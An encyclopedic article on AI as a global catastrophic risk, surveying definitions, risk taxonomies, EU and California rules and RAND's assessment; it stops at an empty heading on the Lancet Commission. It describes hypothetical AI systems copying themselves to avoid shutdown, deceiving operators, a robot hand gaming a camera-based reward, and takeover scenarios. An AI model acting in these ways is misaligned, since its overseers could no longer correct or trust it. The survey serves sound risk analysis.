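# Hostile or uncontrolled deployment of artificial intelligence as a global catastrophic risk

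## What a global catastrophic risk is and how AI came to be listed as one

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that seriously damages human well-being across the world. Familiar examples are nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts. Since the early 2000s, researchers, then a foundation, and then the heads of AI companies have added artificial intelligence (AI) to the list. They are concerned that people might use AI systems to do mass harm, or that AI systems might act in ways nobody can stop. No catastrophe of either kind has happened.

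### What counts as a global catastrophe

Later writers usually start from the definition in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). The editors concede that the term "lacks a sharp definition" and mark its limits by example. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, is too small. One that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion counts, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed. The editors deliberately leave the range in between vague. Baum (2009), reviewing the book for *Risk Analysis*, took the upper figures as the threshold, which is the simplest reading. Global catastrophes by this measure have happened before, and the editors' partial list includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion in China, the influenza pandemic of 1918 and both world wars.

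Existential risks are a much narrower class. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had already defined them as those that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. If terrorists used an AI system to help start an epidemic that killed 20 million people, the event would pass the threshold for a global catastrophe but fall far short of an existential one. Evidence that AI could contribute to such an epidemic is therefore not evidence that AI could end humanity, though people often conflate the two claims in public debate.

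Neither definition requires the danger to be physically real. In the 1940s Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end human life. According to Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2015), Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project, halted it to have the calculation checked. The resulting study found that Teller was wrong but still called further work "highly desirable". Bostrom nevertheless counts the first atomic test as an existential risk because the people who had to decide could not be certain at the time that it was safe. On this view, a hazard belongs on the list for as long as informed people cannot rule it out, which is a low standard.

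### Natural and anthropogenic risks

Asteroids and supervolcanoes are natural risks. Anthropogenic risks arise from human activity and include nuclear war, man-made climate change, engineered pathogens and AI. Researchers in this field generally consider anthropogenic risks the likelier source of disaster over the next century or two, mainly because of the track record of natural ones. Humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so Bostrom argues that these hazards are unlikely to wipe us out in the next two hundred. He estimates that a body a kilometre or more across hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, or roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. He thinks extinction would probably take a body three to ten kilometres across, which is rarer still. Nuclear arsenals have existed for only about eighty years and advanced AI for far less, so neither has a comparable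 track record.

Bostrom himself notes that only a species that survived can look back on its record. Even if natural disasters had sterilised most Earth-like planets, any observers would still find themselves on one of the lucky ones, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. More importantly for AI, the lack of a long record does not show that a human-made risk is high, only that it lacks the limit a long record places on natural risk. Bostrom describes his own estimate, a chance of at least 25 per cent that some existential disaster will strike, as a subjective opinion. The philosopher Toby Ord later published estimates that also put human-made risks well above natural ones.

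The border between the two groups is also blurred. Bostrom and Cirkovic sort their chapters into risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts, but call the sorting "often fairly arbitrary". For example, the number of people an earthquake kills depends largely on where and how people build, and the number killed by a nuclear bomb's fallout depends partly on the wind. The editors put pandemics under unintended consequences because travel and trade spread the germs. They put AI there too, but put nuclear war under hostile acts. In 2008, then, the worry was mostly that a machine would have the wrong goals, and much less that a person would use one to do harm.

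### Hostile and uncontrolled deployment

Current discussion of AI as a global catastrophic risk covers both hostile and uncontrolled deployment. In *hostile deployment*, people deliberately use an AI system to cause mass harm or seize power. For example, a terrorist group might use a chatbot to help make a contagious pathogen. In *uncontrolled deployment*, an AI system acts against or beyond what its developers and users intend, and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. For example, a system that a company has told to keep a computer network running could copy itself onto outside machines so that nobody can switch it off.

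Hostile use and loss of control call for different precautions. Vetting customers doesn't stop a system from pursuing the wrong goal. A more obedient system is no safer in the hands of a customer who wants to kill people, and may be more useful to him.

Real cases can be both hostile and uncontrolled. Bostrom made this point about nanotechnology, the engineering of machines on a molecular scale, and compared it with nuclear weapons. An accidental nuclear war is possible only because governments built large arsenals on purpose and keep them on hair-trigger alert. States can even gain from making their own weapons hard to control, because an adversary may fear a threat that leaves something to chance more than a measured one. In a hypothetical AI case, a government attacks an enemy by releasing an AI system into its networks, and the operators then find that they cannot recall it. Most of the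 damage comes from the system's uncontrolled spread to hospitals and power grids in other countries.

### How AI entered the list

The underlying idea is older than any of these lists. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently clever machine could improve its own design, that each improvement would make further ones possible, and that people would soon be unable to keep up. He called this the "intelligence explosion", as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The resulting machine, far beyond people in general reasoning ability, is usually called a superintelligence.

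Bostrom's 2002 paper ranked possible causes of sudden extinction, which he called "bangs", roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living, "badly programmed superintelligence" and engineered pathogens. In his example of bad programming, the programmers mistake a means for an end. They ask the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom explicitly assumes that a large advantage in intellect would give the machine the power to do this. The paper also covers hostile deployment, describing a small group that controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and uses it to found a stable world government. Bostrom still wanted superintelligence early because he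 thought it would help against the other dangers.

Bostrom's ranking deserves little weight. He offered it as a basis for discussion, and it is plainly one man's judgement, since it puts the end of a simulation ahead of engineered plagues. The definition lasted, as did the habit of discussing AI and nuclear war under one heading.

The 2008 volume included an argument about AI risk, in a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom and Cirkovic introduced the subject cautiously, writing that AI was not "an ongoing or imminent" risk, as pandemics were, but might be the main challenge humanity faces in the long run. Yudkowsky starts by attacking the common mistake of assuming that a machine will do something because it could. In his example, a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it does not follow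 that it will. It is the same mistake to claim that a powerful AI would destroy humanity, or cure diseases, simply because it could.

Instead of discussing what machines "want", Yudkowsky uses the term *optimization process* for a system that steers the world towards a narrow target. Someone whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns but can predict that they will reach the airport. Similarly, if an optimizer is strong enough, the outcome depends almost entirely on its target. One of the two ways Yudkowsky says well-meaning builders can get the target wrong is philosophical failure, in which they aim at the wrong thing. For example, programmers might build in their favourite political system, which is only a means to an end, and leave the machine no way to reconsider it if it makes people miserable.

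In a technical failure, the goal is sound but the code does something else. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about army researchers who trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network then sorted another 100 photographs without error, but when the Pentagon tried it on its own pictures, the results were no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warns that the story may be apocryphal, but says that failures of this type are a real concern for people who build neural networks. A test cannot expose a flaw if it shares the conditions that produced the flaw. A system might therefore behave well throughout development and go wrong only when it has become too capable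 for its makers to correct. Yudkowsky was criticising Bill Hibbard's plan for machines that love human happiness. Hibbard replied that the comparison does not hold in general for reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by reward.

Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report, published by the Global Challenges Foundation, set rules for selecting risks. It excluded dangers of limited impact, such as tsunamis, those that nobody can do anything about, such as nearby gamma-ray bursts, and those already covered by other entries. It listed AI as an "emerging risk", along with synthetic biology, nanotechnology and unknown consequences, and classed nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as "current risks". Pamlin and Armstrong gave rough probabilities, which they called placeholders, and thought none of the twelve risks likely to lead directly to the worst outcome. The Guardian's *Artificial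 intelligence and nanotechnology 'threaten civilisation'* (2015) was less reserved, with two of the emerging risks in its headline and nuclear war only in the text, though it did mention that AI might help against many of the other dangers. The foundation's *Global Challenges Annual Report 2018* still gave AI its own heading among the risks, but no longer gave one to nanotechnology.

These three works are not independent assessments. The record up to 2015 shows one school of thought reaching more readers. Bostrom wrote one of the works and co-edited another. He also directed the Oxford institute where Armstrong worked, and the Global Challenges Foundation credits him with "a particularly important role" in the 2015 report.

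### The Statement on AI Risk

In 2023 a much larger and different group of people endorsed the claim. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which calls for making the reduction of the danger of human extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had proposed the one-sentence form because he expected it to draw a broader consensus than a longer letter. The hundreds of signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear disarmament.

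The sentence gives no mechanism or probability, and it covers hostile and uncontrolled deployment without distinguishing them. It concerns extinction, which is a narrower and more demanding claim than global catastrophe. The signatories asked for priority, which depends on how bad the outcome would be and how much anyone can do about it as well as how likely it is, so the wording does not imply that AI is as likely to kill people as a pandemic is. The statement is best treated as testimony that many of the people who build and study these systems thought the danger serious enough to say so in public.

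Some commentators in the press suggested that the company heads who signed the statement wanted publicity or hoped for regulatory capture, in which firms bend the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. They argued that a company benefits when the public believes its product is powerful enough to threaten the world. Sceptics added that signatories kept funding AI research, and that the field had missed earlier milestones, such as self-driving cars. Other critics, including some from Human Rights Watch, wanted scientists to focus on harms already under way. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, objected to warnings about machines with a will of their own from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". She and the philosopher Émile P. Torres also suggested that ideologies concerned with humanity's far future, including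 transhumanism and longtermism, might have influenced the statement.

Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center, answered that bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponization were urgent too, and that societies can manage several risks at once. Alongside the statement, the Center had explained that people still found it hard to speak up about extreme risks and that it hoped to make this easier.

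Hendrycks's answer deals fairly well with the complaint about distraction but does not address the one about self-interest. The self-interest complaint is strong against executives but much weaker against a disarmament specialist with no product to sell. Even a self-interested warning can be true, although it deserves less trust. The missed milestones are more relevant to when dangerous systems might arrive than to what they would do. The complaint about ideology has some support in the founding texts, since Bostrom's 2002 paper counts a permanent failure to reach a "posthuman" future as an existential disaster. But people who do not share that hope can still want to prevent an event that kills ten million people.

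### Judging a risk without a past instance

Researchers can use craters and sky surveys to estimate the risk from asteroids within fairly narrow limits. Bostrom and Cirkovic contrast this with a biological terrorist attack or a global tyranny, for which no comparable data exist, so any analysis has to rely on plausibility arguments, analogies and judgement. They still include such risks, because excluding them would leave out many of the largest. AI is hard to assess even compared with these risks. People usually learn to live with a hazard through trial and error, which cannot work for a disaster from which nobody recovers, and nobody can stage the whole event as an experiment. In 2015 the World Economic Forum wrote that synthetic biology and AI carry risks that "cannot be fully assessed in the laboratory", in a passage that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge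 reproduced.

Researchers can study the steps that would lead to an AI catastrophe. A catastrophe through hostile deployment requires an AI system that gives real help with a weapon, people who want to use it, and defences that fail. One through uncontrolled deployment requires a system that departs from its instructions, has the means to do enormous damage, and goes uncorrected for long enough to do it. A controlled trial can measure how much AI helps a novice in a laboratory, but not how many novices want to start an epidemic. Incident reports document AI systems disobeying instructions on a small scale. Theoretical work can describe how a system beyond human control might behave, but cannot establish how often to expect one. Forecasters estimate the probability of the whole sequence, and comparative assessments, including one by a Lancet Commission, consider AI alongside hazards with a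 longer history. The probability of a catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, so even excellent evidence about one step cannot settle the total without evidence about the others.

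## Classifications of how AI could cause a catastrophe

Sorting AI catastrophes into hostile and uncontrolled ones leaves some cases out. For example, AI could help one nuclear power track a rival's missile submarines. The rival could then no longer count on striking back after an attack, so it would have a reason to fire first in a crisis. Nuclear war would become more likely even though the AI worked as intended and nobody misused it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) used this example in *Thinking About Risks From AI* to argue that the usual division into misuse and accidents needed a third category, structure.

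Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "structure" to mean the incentives and circumstances under which people act. They point to situations in which the danger would be much the same whoever held the job. People who think in terms of misuse or accidents can miss this because they look for a malicious person to stop or an engineer who should have been more careful. For example, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

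Most accidents have structural causes if one looks far enough back. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore warns that a separate category for structural risk has vague boundaries and overlaps with misuse and accident. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter placed disasters that nobody intends but somebody carelessly allows between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, countered that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects the choice of remedies because liability law can deter a careless company but does little to prevent honest mistakes.

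*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses four categories: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. The AI race corresponds roughly to structural risks, and the paper splits accidents into organizational risks and rogue AIs. Organizational risks come from the people who run AI projects, for instance when staff leak a dangerous model or managers suppress warnings. Rogue AI covers faults in the system itself, such as pursuing a flawed goal to extremes or deceiving its operators.

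A single catastrophe could have several of these sources. For example, a company racing its competitors might cut testing short, its staff might keep quiet about the results, and a thief might then steal the model and release it with instructions to do damage. Adding up the probabilities estimated for each category would count that event three times, under the race, organizational risks and malicious use.

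### Who meant to do it

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, wanted a classification that could not miss anything. They borrowed a method from safety engineering, the fault tree, which starts from a disaster and divides its possible causes until every case has a place. Their disaster is harm from AI to a whole society, and they ask about the people who created the technology:

1. Is one group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for it? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
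2. Did the creators expect a major effect on society? If not, the result was "bigger than expected", as when a research prototype leaks.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, it was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, they showed willful indifference, like a firm that tolerates pollution for the sake of profit.
5. Were they acting for a state? If so, this is state weaponization, and otherwise criminal weaponization.

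A classification is useful if it helps people notice dangers they had overlooked. Covering every case is not enough, since, as Critch and Russell point out, sorting disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also do that. Their own classification draws attention to an overlooked danger, diffusion of responsibility. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, share-trading programs from many firms reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage.

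Critch and Russell imagine a much worse case. Companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, and the automated companies prefer to trade with each other because it is faster. Eventually they form a closed loop that needs no human workers or customers and uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By then people depend on these companies for their basic needs and cannot easily shut them down. Deployment is uncontrolled here even though no single machine rebels, so testing systems one at a time would not reveal the problem. The questions concern creators' intentions, so they work less well when a terrorist misuses a chatbot that a company built for office work.

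*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. It classifies scenarios by who, if anyone, intended to kill: nobody, states, institutions, individuals, or the AI itself. A scenario that fits several categories goes under the first that applies in that order. The paper also applies the criminal law rule of transferred intent, under which someone who sets out to murder one person and kills a crowd has still committed murder. A war that kills nearly everyone therefore counts as intentional even if no government wanted that outcome.

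Critch and Tsimerman illustrate each answer with a story because they are replying to people who hear that AI might cause extinction and ask "But how?" In the story about states, leaders program red lines into fleets of military drones to show toughness. One violation sets off an automatic counterattack, which crosses another line, and leaders who try to stop the escalation look weak at home. In the story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a lethal pathogen and offers its private vaccine as a bargaining chip, but the bargaining fails.

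The stories answer the question in that they describe routes to extinction with no obvious impossibility, but they don't show how likely those routes are. Each detail that makes a story more vivid must also happen, so the full story is less probable than a vaguer version.

### Sorting by harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose lead author is Yoshua Bengio, groups risks mainly by how the harm arises and then by its type. Malicious use includes criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include loss of control and ordinary unreliability. Systemic risks include effects on labour markets and human autonomy. Few of these would amount to a global catastrophe, and the report has no separate heading for war or nuclear command.

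Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, concentrates on six dangers that could be catastrophic. They are CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyber offense, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Leading AI companies already test for abilities relevant to the first three. Chin then rates each danger on seven dimensions:

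- intent: whether anyone means to do harm
- competency: whether the AI does harm by succeeding at something or by failing
- entity: whether humans or AI systems act
- polarity: whether one agent is involved or many
- linearity: whether cause leads straight to effect or works through feedback
- reach: whether the harm falls on those involved or spills over to others
- order: whether the harm is a direct effect or the effect of an effect

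CBRN weapons and cyber offense get the same ratings except on who acts, since an AI agent could in theory carry out a cyberattack alone. Gradual loss of control is rated quite differently, as unintended, caused by many agents and driven by feedback. These differences matter when choosing precautions. Checking customers' identities, for example, may stop a poisoner but cannot stop a gradual loss of control. Chin also traces a path from hazard to event to consequence for each danger. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is capable, general-purpose AI, which people want, so most precautions have to come later in the path, in how societies adapt to it.

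Some of the ratings are hard to accept. Chin describes the reach of CBRN risk as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mostly on those directly involved, although most victims of an engineered epidemic would have nothing to do with the attacker or the AI. Chin rates the order of gradual loss of control as "variable" in the discussion but "first-order" in the summary table. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and gives no probabilities.

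Writers on AI risk also disagree about causes. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of earlier classifications, codes each published risk by who or what causes it and whether they do so on purpose. Its sources consistently attribute malicious use to humans acting deliberately. They disagree about whether people or AI systems cause the loss of human agency, and whether they do so deliberately.

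### Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers need categories that a company can apply before anything goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers one way to meet them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers who sign the code must always assess four "specified" systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation.

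Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples. The drafters listed features that should guide the choice of these risks, but set no minimum death toll. Chin's summary of the features includes how fast a harm develops, whether it cascades and whether anyone can reverse it.

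California's lawmakers did choose a number. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The other is the destruction or loss of property worth "more than one billion dollars". A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The full definition, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, requires the harm to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

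- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition's clause on cyberattacks does not cover a criminal who closely directs an AI system, because a human is supervising it. Gradual loss of control is also left out, because it involves no single incident. The definition also excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form and lawful activity of the federal government, which includes much military use of AI.

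The threshold is far below a global catastrophe in Bostrom and Cirkovic's sense. Their clear case, 10 million deaths, is 200,000 times the Californian figure, so a model could pose a "catastrophic risk" under California law without posing a global one. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, had required more than 100 people. The low threshold suits the law's purpose, because a warning system has to respond to events far smaller than the ones it is meant to prevent. SB 53 makes large developers publish how they assess such risks, and makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

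### The mechanisms compared

The table sets the main mechanisms against the classifications that include them. The words in brackets give the heading under which each appears.

| Mechanism | Research classifications | EU code's four specified risks | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Hendrycks and colleagues (malicious use); *International AI Safety Report 2026* (malicious use); Chin (CBRN); Critch and Tsimerman (institutions) | Yes | Yes |
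| Cyberattack | Zwetsloot and Dafoe (structure); Hendrycks and colleagues (AI race); *International AI Safety Report 2026* (malicious use); Chin (cyber offense) | Yes | If no human meaningfully oversees it |
| Military and nuclear use | Zwetsloot and Dafoe (structure); Hendrycks and colleagues (AI race); Critch and Russell (state weaponization); Chin (geopolitical risk); Critch and Tsimerman (states) | Nuclear threats only | Help with nuclear weapons; lawful federal activity exempt |
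| Seizure of power | Hendrycks and colleagues (malicious use); Chin (in passing, beside CBRN) | No | No |
| Manipulation | Zwetsloot and Dafoe (misuse); Hendrycks and colleagues (malicious use); Critch and Russell (willful indifference); *International AI Safety Report 2026* (malicious use) | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Hendrycks and colleagues (rogue AIs); Critch and Russell (diffusion of responsibility); *International AI Safety Report 2026* (malfunctions); Chin (sudden and gradual); Critch and Tsimerman (nobody, or the AI itself) | Yes | Yes |

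Classifications agree least on whether to include seizure of power. Neither the four risks in the EU code nor the Californian definition mentions it, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats it as a danger that remains even if developers make their systems perfectly obedient. Whoever controlled artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities, could use it to dominate the world if it gave them a decisive advantage over every rival. Preventing this once would not be enough, since the people in control can change.

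Most of the lists include manipulation, and experiments have found that conversations with AI systems can shift people's political views. Still, few writers treat manipulation as a catastrophe in itself, because persuasion does mass harm only through what people then do. If an AI system persuaded someone to launch a missile, back a coup or switch off a safeguard, any resulting catastrophe would already belong to another category. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to an exception. They worry that AI propaganda could wear away people's shared sense of what is true, which would make it harder to respond to any danger, but it is difficult to say at what point this would become a disaster in its own right.

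### How a local failure becomes global

These schemes all start from AI, whereas *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin et al., 2018) starts from the world that a disaster would damage. It describes a catastrophe by the critical system it hits, how the damage spreads across the world, and how people and institutions fail to prevent or limit it. Critical systems include the climate, the human body and the networks that supply food and power.

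In the earlier example of a government that attacks an enemy with an AI system it cannot recall, the critical system affected is electricity, along with the water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries that depend on it. The damage spreads because the software copies itself through networks that cross borders. Prevention fails because the government's officials skip a test that would have shown that the software does not respond to a recall order, the secrecy of the operation keeps other governments from learning in time what they are dealing with, and the power companies cannot run their equipment by hand.

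The exercise shows that some precautions need no theory of AI. Manual controls and spare equipment, for example, would also help after an ordinary cyberattack or a severe solar storm. The exercise also shows what has to go wrong before a failure becomes global. If the same software could not copy itself, or if the power companies could disconnect in time, the result might be a week of severe disruption in one country. The method helps less with a highly capable system that can look for new routes whenever people block one, because there is no fixed way of spreading to describe.

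### Separate hazard or risk multiplier

In this example AI makes a familiar danger worse. Some analysts think AI risk in general is best understood this way, with AI as a risk multiplier that makes war, epidemics and cyberattacks more likely or more severe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sets out this approach in detail. The Federation prepared it through workshops with more than 300 participants, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, provided funding. *Converging Risks* concludes that AI risk "does not sit within any single domain or threat actor".

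The Federation uses a formula from national security work:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the intent of people who might do harm multiplied by their capability. Vulnerability means the weaknesses they can exploit, and consequence means the resulting damage. In the Federation's example of polio, the virus survived, but vaccination greatly reduced the number of people it could infect, so the risk fell sharply. AI could raise all three factors at once by giving attackers more ability, adding opaque software to important systems and leaving less time to respond. Because the factors multiply, doubling the threat, raising vulnerability by half and making the consequences a fifth worse would make the risk 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.6 times as high.

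The Federation warns against treating the formula as a law of nature, because the factors affect each other. For example, attackers adapt to new defences. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the training and equipment to make new pathogens, and argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number. If AI raised the number to 300,000, the risk would rise tenfold. This assumes that the newcomers would be as likely as today's specialists to want a pandemic and to succeed in making one. They might be less competent, or more of them might have murderous intentions, since long scientific training may put off people who want to kill.

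If the formula counts only people as threats, it gives a risk of zero when nobody intends harm, however capable AI becomes. People who regard AI as a separate hazard think this is wrong, because a system beyond human control could do enormous damage without anyone intending it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that poor oversight of a powerful system, which is a vulnerability, might allow the system itself to become a threat. Its shorter briefing, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, likewise describes AI as worsening existing risks and possibly presenting new ones.

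How seriously to take loss of control as a separate hazard depends on what one expects AI to become. The Federation distinguishes three views. On the "mirage" view, AI is overhyped, and the main dangers are fraud, wasted money and premature use. On the "normal technology" view, AI is a powerful tool, like electricity, and the people and institutions that use it remain the actors. On the "autonomous power" view, AI systems may become actors themselves. Someone who holds the normal technology view can accept almost every warning about AI-assisted weapons and still think the risk of losing control is exaggerated.

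The weapon used does not show whether AI is the source of a threat or a multiplier of an existing one, since an uncontrolled AI system might use the same pathogen as a terrorist. In Chin's example of sudden loss of control, a superintelligent system creates bioweapons and builds drones. A more useful test is whether the catastrophe would still happen in a world without hostile people. An epidemic that an AI system starts in pursuit of its own goal would, but one that a terrorist starts with a chatbot's help would not, so AI is a multiplier in the terrorist's case. The terrorist's epidemic also complicates rankings of global risks by size, because it could be classified under pandemics or under AI, and counting it under both would count the same deaths twice.

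## Assessments that set AI beside nuclear war, pandemics and environmental collapse

Several organisations have listed AI with nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage and tried to assess them all in the same way. The two most detailed attempts come from RAND, an American policy research institute, and from a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet*. RAND's researchers responded to the uncertainty about AI by declining to put a number on the danger, while the Lancet's commissioners estimated how many years of healthy life people could lose to it by 2100.

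### An assessment required by law

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed by the US Congress in 2022, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. It also calls for a strategy to protect civilians and an exercise to test that strategy. The Department of Homeland Security gave the assessment to a research centre that RAND runs on its behalf. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

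Congress chose the hazards, so AI's presence on this list is not a finding. The Act refers to the "use and development of emerging technologies", which RAND's team took to mean AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. The team covered synthetic biology under pandemics.

The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", without specifying a death toll. Willis and colleagues considered the usual threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, but noted that writers on global catastrophes leave out cancer, which kills about 10 million people every year, and cardiovascular disease, which kills more than 20 million. The threshold must therefore be meant for new events with a sudden onset. But that would also exclude slow harms such as those from climate change, so the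 RAND team used the threshold only alongside other measures.

They looked at four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of what they call human capability, which includes bodily health and control over one's surroundings. A disaster that killed relatively few people could still count as a catastrophe if it brought government and trade to a halt. This matters for AI because some feared outcomes, such as a permanent loss of human control, need not start with mass death.

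For each hazard, the team assessed its causes, its consequences, how it might change over the next decade, what could be done about it and how good the evidence is. They used published, unclassified literature and ran no experiments or forecasts of their own.

Risk analysts often multiply probability by consequence and compare the results. Willis and colleagues did not rely on this method for two reasons. First, several of the hazards have too little evidence to support a reliable probability estimate, and structured surveys of experts would not help much where the experts have so little to go on. Second, the hazards arise from such different processes that, in their view, listing the estimates side by side would obscure more than it revealed. Geologists can estimate from old deposits that a supereruption happens about once every 15,000 years, whereas published estimates of the chance of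 nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 per cent.

### RAND's findings on AI

Willis and colleagues point out that AI, unlike an asteroid or a pathogen, has no physical effect of its own. They compare it to petrol poured on a fire and conclude that its risks are best understood "primarily as an amplification of existing risks". In the previous section's terms, they regard AI as a risk multiplier.

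In their account, both malicious use and systems with the wrong goals could multiply other risks. Wrong goals can come from *specification failure*, in which developers give a system an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to pick up a ball, with a person judging its success through a camera. The training rewarded apparent success, so the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball. The same problem can arise when AI manages something larger. A system told to maximise farm output might speed up deforestation if its goal placed no value on forests.

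Errors like these can be hard to find and fix. Engineers often cannot tell why a neural network produced a given output, and they cannot patch it like ordinary software. They may have to retrain it, and some research suggests that retraining can hide a fault instead of removing it. People also tend to trust automated systems too much and stop checking them.

RAND's team thought it likely that AI would be used in fields that are already dangerous, but they expected the outcome to depend largely on the fields themselves. Whether an AI failure in finance or the power supply became a global catastrophe would depend on how fragile and tightly connected those systems were. In 2012, for example, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in a day, but the damage did not spread far enough to threaten the world economy. The team judged AI about as likely to cause a global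 environmental catastrophe as people are without it, and added that this likelihood "seems high as it is".

They were more sceptical about AI systems taking power from humanity. They found "no compelling evidence" that this could happen within 30 years and called the likelihood over a century unknowable. When they asked what a highly capable system would have to do to cause a catastrophe, they found mostly philosophical thought experiments.

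Willis and colleagues warn that low confidence "is not a proxy for low probability"; it means that the present understanding could easily change. They also reported little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling of any kind on AI risk, so the literature could hardly have contained compelling evidence in either direction. The literature has since grown. Critch and Tsimerman's stories of 2025, for example, offer possible answers to what a system would have to do. Most of the tests and incidents involving AI agents also came after RAND published. The team's scepticism fairly summarises what researchers had shown by early 2024, but it is weak support for any claim about 2054.

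People have quoted the assessment as saying both that AI risk is rising and that nobody can tell, and the text supports both readings. In a table of trends for the next decade, the team marked AI as "increasing", along with nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. In the accompanying text, they discussed AI separately and wrote that the uncertainties make it difficult to judge the change "with any confidence". The two statements are compatible if the first is about the direction of the change and the second is about its size. AI systems are becoming more capable and more widely used, so there is reason to expect more risk, but there is no baseline from which to measure the increase.

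For the other hazards, RAND's team listed ways to respond and recover, such as stockpiling food and medicine, developing vaccines faster, and planning to keep governments running. For AI they wrote "not applicable", because the routes to disaster are too uncertain. This conclusion is harder to defend, because if AI does its damage mainly by making wars and epidemics worse, the same food and vaccines would help. Their reason is persuasive only for a takeover by a system able to defeat each precaution in turn, which is the case they thought least supported.

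### The Lancet Commission's seventeen threats

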